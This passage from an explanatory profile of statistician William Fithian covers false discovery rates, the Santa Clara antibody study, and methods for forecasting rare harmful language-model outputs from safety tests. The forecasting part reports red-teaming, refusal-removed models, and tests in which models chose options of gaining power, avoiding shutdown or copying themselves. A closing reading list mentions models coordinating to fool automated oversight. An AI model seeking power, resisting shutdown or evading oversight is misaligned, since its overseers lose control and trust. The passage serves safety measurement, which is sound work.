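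One of their simulations has 3,000 normal test statistics, of which 2,850 have mean 0 (true nulls) and 150 have mean 2 (real effects). At a value of 3, the bell curve's height is 0.0044 for a true null and 0.242 for a real effect. Multiplying by the numbers of each gives 12.6 and 36.3, so the local false discovery rate is 12.6/48.9, or 26%. Among all statistics of 3 or more, the expected false share is only about 14%, because that group includes much larger values. The q-value estimates this second kind of share, so readers who treat it as the chance that a single finding is false will be too confident. In the simulation, hypotheses with a q-value of 25% were null about half the time.

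The definition allows the tests to be dependent, but estimating the rate from data requires many tests, fairly weak dependence and an assumption about the distribution of p-values, such as that small ones are more common than large ones. The result also depends on which tests the analyst groups together. If a biologist has good reason to think one gene more promising than the others, the rate for the whole group is not the right probability for that gene, and a smaller group may be better. Xiang and colleagues also show that the exact guarantee for the last finding can fail when p-values can take only certain values, as in permutation tests, though adding a small random amount to each p-value restores it.

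Fithian's two papers with Tijana Zrnic address the winner's curse, the tendency of the best-looking candidate's estimate to be too high because luck helped it win. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) narrows simultaneous intervals like those of Berk and colleagues by accounting only for the questions that could plausibly have been selected, given the data. If one drug in a trial is far ahead of the other nineteen, no other drug had a realistic chance of winning, so the interval needs little widening. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) develops the zoom correction, a related method for winners.

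### The Santa Clara antibody study

In April 2020 Fithian took part in a public dispute about false positives in coronavirus testing. Eran Bendavid, Jay Bhattacharya and other researchers had tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for the test's accuracy and the county's population, they estimated that between 2.49% and 4.16% of residents had been infected, at least 50 times the number of confirmed cases. The result suggested that the virus was much less deadly than many people feared.

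The 50 positives were only 1.5% of the sample, so even a small false positive rate could account for many of them. According to Salon's *Scientists feud over hyped Stanford coronavirus antibody study* (2020), the test had given 2 false positives in 371 samples known to be negative, a rate of 0.54%. At that rate, about 18 of the 50 positives would be false. But 371 samples are too few to determine the rate precisely. If it were really 1.5%, enough to explain all 50 positives, the chance of seeing two or fewer false positives in 371 samples would still be about 8%, so a statistical test at the 5% level would not rule it out. Robert Siegel, a Stanford microbiologist, told The Stanford Daily that every positive result could be false unless the test was almost perfect.

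Fithian wrote a note that treated the question as a hypothesis test. He also criticized the study's standard error, the measure of uncertainty behind its confidence intervals. *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, cites Fithian in reporting that the intervals were wrong even setting aside doubts about the population adjustments. Subtracting 0.54% from 1.5% leaves about 1%, and by a rough calculation, roughly three quarters of the variance of that difference comes from the 371 control samples, not from the 3,330 residents.

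A separate Bayesian analysis, *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, estimated the test's accuracy and the infection rate together and put the rate between 0.27% and 3.21%. Bendavid and colleagues later revised their paper with more data on the test's accuracy. They now estimated the rate at 2.8%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 4.7%, about twice as wide as the range they first reported.

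## 2025 and 2026: forecasting rare language model behavior

If one query in a million gets a language model to give dangerous instructions, a test of 1,000 queries will miss the problem 99.9% of the time, but a million real queries have a 63% chance of including at least one such query. Jones and colleagues aimed to forecast these failures from tests in which none occur.

Their method relies on language models generating text partly at random, so the same query might get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a sampled reply shows the behavior being tested. Even when every reply in a test is safe, some queries have a much higher p than others, and the highest values indicate how close the model came to failing.

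### From the ten riskiest queries to a forecast

The Gumbel-tail method first converts each elicitation probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. It is −2.63 when p is one in a million, −2.22 when p is one in 10,000 and 0.37 when p is one half. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

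log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that only one query in n exceeds, set S equal to 1/n. The left side becomes −log n, and solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The 2025 paper has log n − b here, which does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign.

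Converting the score back to a probability gives −log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a). Since a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
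|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 0.065 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.45 |

With the printed sign, the formula gives about 0.99 for 1,000 queries in this example, where the measured value is 0.0001. Forecasts that bad could not have produced the accuracy Jones and colleagues report, so the sign is almost certainly a misprint, not an experimental error.

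Extreme value theory, which Fithian had used in the 2013 paper on heavy-tailed data, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three types. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of the required shape, but the theory does not determine which type applies to a language model. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by a loose analogy with the way a model's error falls as training continues, so the main evidence for the line is how well it predicts.

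The line yields three kinds of forecast. Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries, as in the table. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold. In the example, the line puts p above one half for about one query in 2.4 billion. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each query once. It can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 10,000 queries each have a p of 0.0001, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

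### The tests on Claude 3 and 3.5

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models that are now several generations old. To study misuse, they generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, using a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. They mostly measured the probability that the target model would output one particular harmful sentence. This probability can be calculated in a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

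They then split the queries into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets, and compared each forecast with the measured result. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for extreme ones.

| Forecast | Unit of average error | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
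| Behavior frequency, misuse | powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | probability | 0.05 | 0.12 |

In the best-known result, 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all settings, including evaluation sets of only 100 queries, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of these misses involved tiny probabilities, some near 10⁻⁴⁰, where even a huge relative error has no practical importance. Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates, and the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

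A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each query and counted those containing a key term anywhere. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation set would remain the highest. The test extended only to 10,000 queries, and a key term is only a rough sign of useful instructions.

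For misaligned actions, they wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model a role such as sales or medical assistant. The model then answered two-option questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The overall error of 0.05 includes easy cases in which the evaluation set already contained a bad choice. When no probability in the evaluation set exceeded one half, the method's error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. When they combined the answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

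They also used the forecasts to allocate a budget for red-teaming, the deliberate search for queries that make a model misbehave. They could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often right. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

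### Where the forecast can fail

The method extrapolates a long way from only ten data points. In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores cover the range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and a forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line by two more factors of ten. If the riskiest query in the example had by chance had a p of 10⁻³·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, a line through the same two levels would predict 0.064 at 100,000 queries instead of 0.017. The method does not give an uncertainty range for its forecasts, although Jones and colleagues suggest adding one.

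The forecasts also tend to be too high, for a reason Schwarzer and Niekum identified. The fit treats the top query out of 1,000 as a one-in-1,001 event. Its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is closer to one in 1,800, while the tenth-highest is about one in 105, close to the assumed one in 100. The fit therefore assumes too small a change in rarity for the same rise in scores, which makes the line too steep. Changing the positions assumed for the ten points can remove this bias, but not the random error.

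A more serious problem arises when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. The ten highest scores then come only from the common kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The earlier finding that the method usually errs on the safe side therefore does not hold for every set of prompts.

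In these tests, both sets of queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behavior after release or attackers adapt to the model. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, up to sizes that a developer could in principle test directly. The method is most valuable for extrapolating from thousands of queries to billions, but this is also its least tested use.

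Schwarzer and Niekum responded by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They argue that no forecaster that sees only common queries can succeed if scores on those queries carry little information about rare ones. They trained models to make the straight-line forecast accurate, with safeguards to prevent the training from doing this by making the models riskier. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst leak probability. They warn that a model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this in 4-billion-parameter models and found no leaks after training.

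### Cheaper estimates for each query

Jones and colleagues had suggested importance sampling as a way to measure elicitation probabilities without huge numbers of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues developed such a method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely there as in the original. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the original model is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or 0.0001. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would probably contain no harmful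 ones.

The method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy. It also lets a researcher estimate the chance of any reply that a language model judge labels harmful, instead of the chance of one fixed sentence. It requires access to the weights of the model being studied, and the judge can mislabel replies.

Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the original wording had about a one-in-8-million chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B, while the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings had a 28% chance. A test that uses one wording of each request could therefore miss most of the risk. They then used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries, with good results. But their deployment set was only a little over twice the size of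 the evaluation set, which made this a much easier extrapolation than the hundredfold ones in the 2025 paper.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate across models instead of across numbers of queries. They blend the next-word predictions of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a copy that has lost its tendency to refuse. As the original model's weight in the blend increases, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line. If the rate is 10% in an even blend and 1% when the original has 70% of the weight, extending the line gives about 0.03% for the original alone.

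The thirtyfold saving in their title comes from a task in which the method had to pick out, from prompts with no harmful reply in 100 attempts, those with at least one in 100,000. This does not show that the method estimates each rate precisely, and they tested only one model. They also note that the pattern in the 2025 paper may reflect differences between the prompts in a collection more than variation in one model's replies. A developer assessing the risk of a deployment needs to account for both, but a forecast applies to a model and a set of prompts together, and may not hold for the same model with other users.

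Both methods need access to a model's internals or its word probabilities. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's replies. It works in stages, each time keeping the prompts that produced the most extreme replies and generating variations on them. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, the estimated probability is one in 1,000. The researchers applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They measured excessively long replies and, for the ten open models, repetitive ones. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often real users would see the behavior. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose precision when events are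 rare enough, so the problem that Jones and colleagues described remained open in September 2026.

### How Fithian came to be an author

There is no public account of how Fithian joined the project or what he contributed. He is eighth of the paper's ten listed authors. Eight of the others worked at Anthropic and one at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Erik Jones and Meg Tong are marked as equal contributors, but neither the paper nor its appendix states what each author did. The acknowledgements do not say how the collaboration began, and the summary that Jones and colleagues published on Anthropic's website does not mention Fithian.

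Jones and Fithian may have come to work together through shared colleagues. Jones published a 2023 paper on auditing language models with Anca Dragan, Aditi Raghunathan and Jacob Steinhardt, and Dragan and Steinhardt are Berkeley professors. Fithian's experience with estimating tails from limited data may also have played a part. It isn't clear from this who approached whom, or whether Fithian designed the Gumbel-tail method.

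The paper did not mark a change in Fithian's main research, which still concerned the false discovery rate later in 2025.

### The reading group and Berkeley AI Risk

In spring 2026, Fithian ran a graduate reading group on AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, with the philosopher Wes Holliday and Sean Richardson, a statistics PhD student. Richardson works on causal inference, AI evaluation and interpretability. The group's page, UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), lists questions about which claims about a model's inner workings are "meaningful, useful, and reliable" as systems become more capable, how researchers can tell whether their methods are working, and how those methods can help reduce risks to society.

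The schedule ran from January 23 to May 8. The early readings covered the purpose of interpretability and its links to neuroscience and AI safety. The longest part covered methods, such as editing a fact stored in a model or testing a proposed explanation by intervening on the model's internal activity. In one reading, Arditi and others trace refusals to a single direction in that activity, and Angell and colleagues used the paper's technique to build their less safe models. The last two sessions covered the danger of a trained model pursuing its own goals, and an experiment in which language models coordinated to fool automated oversight.

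Students could earn course credit by attending and completing a group project, with a public poster session in May. UC Berkeley's project guidelines allow partial answers to hard questions and encourage teams to combine fields.

The reading group's page also directs participants to Berkeley AI Risk, a community of faculty and students that Fithian and Holliday organize. According to its website, members are concerned about AI's risks to society and how to reduce them. Questions on the site include how to prevent people from gradually losing influence as AI systems take over social roles, and how to avoid concentrations of power if human labor loses value. Another is whether humanity could choose not to build autonomous, generally intelligent AI, as it has chosen not to clone humans.

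The group also runs a speaker series, which has included a talk by Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US (Berkeley Talks, *An evolutionary biologist makes the case for pausing AI*). PauseAI US seeks a global pause in advanced AI development. The fall 2026 series was due to open on September 8 with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (Berkeley AI Risk, *Nate Soares talk + pizza*, 2026).

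Organizing these activities shows that Fithian takes an active interest in AI risk, but the speakers' views are their own, and the website presents the group's. Fithian does not appear to have published a personal statement on how serious the risks are or whether AI development should pause.
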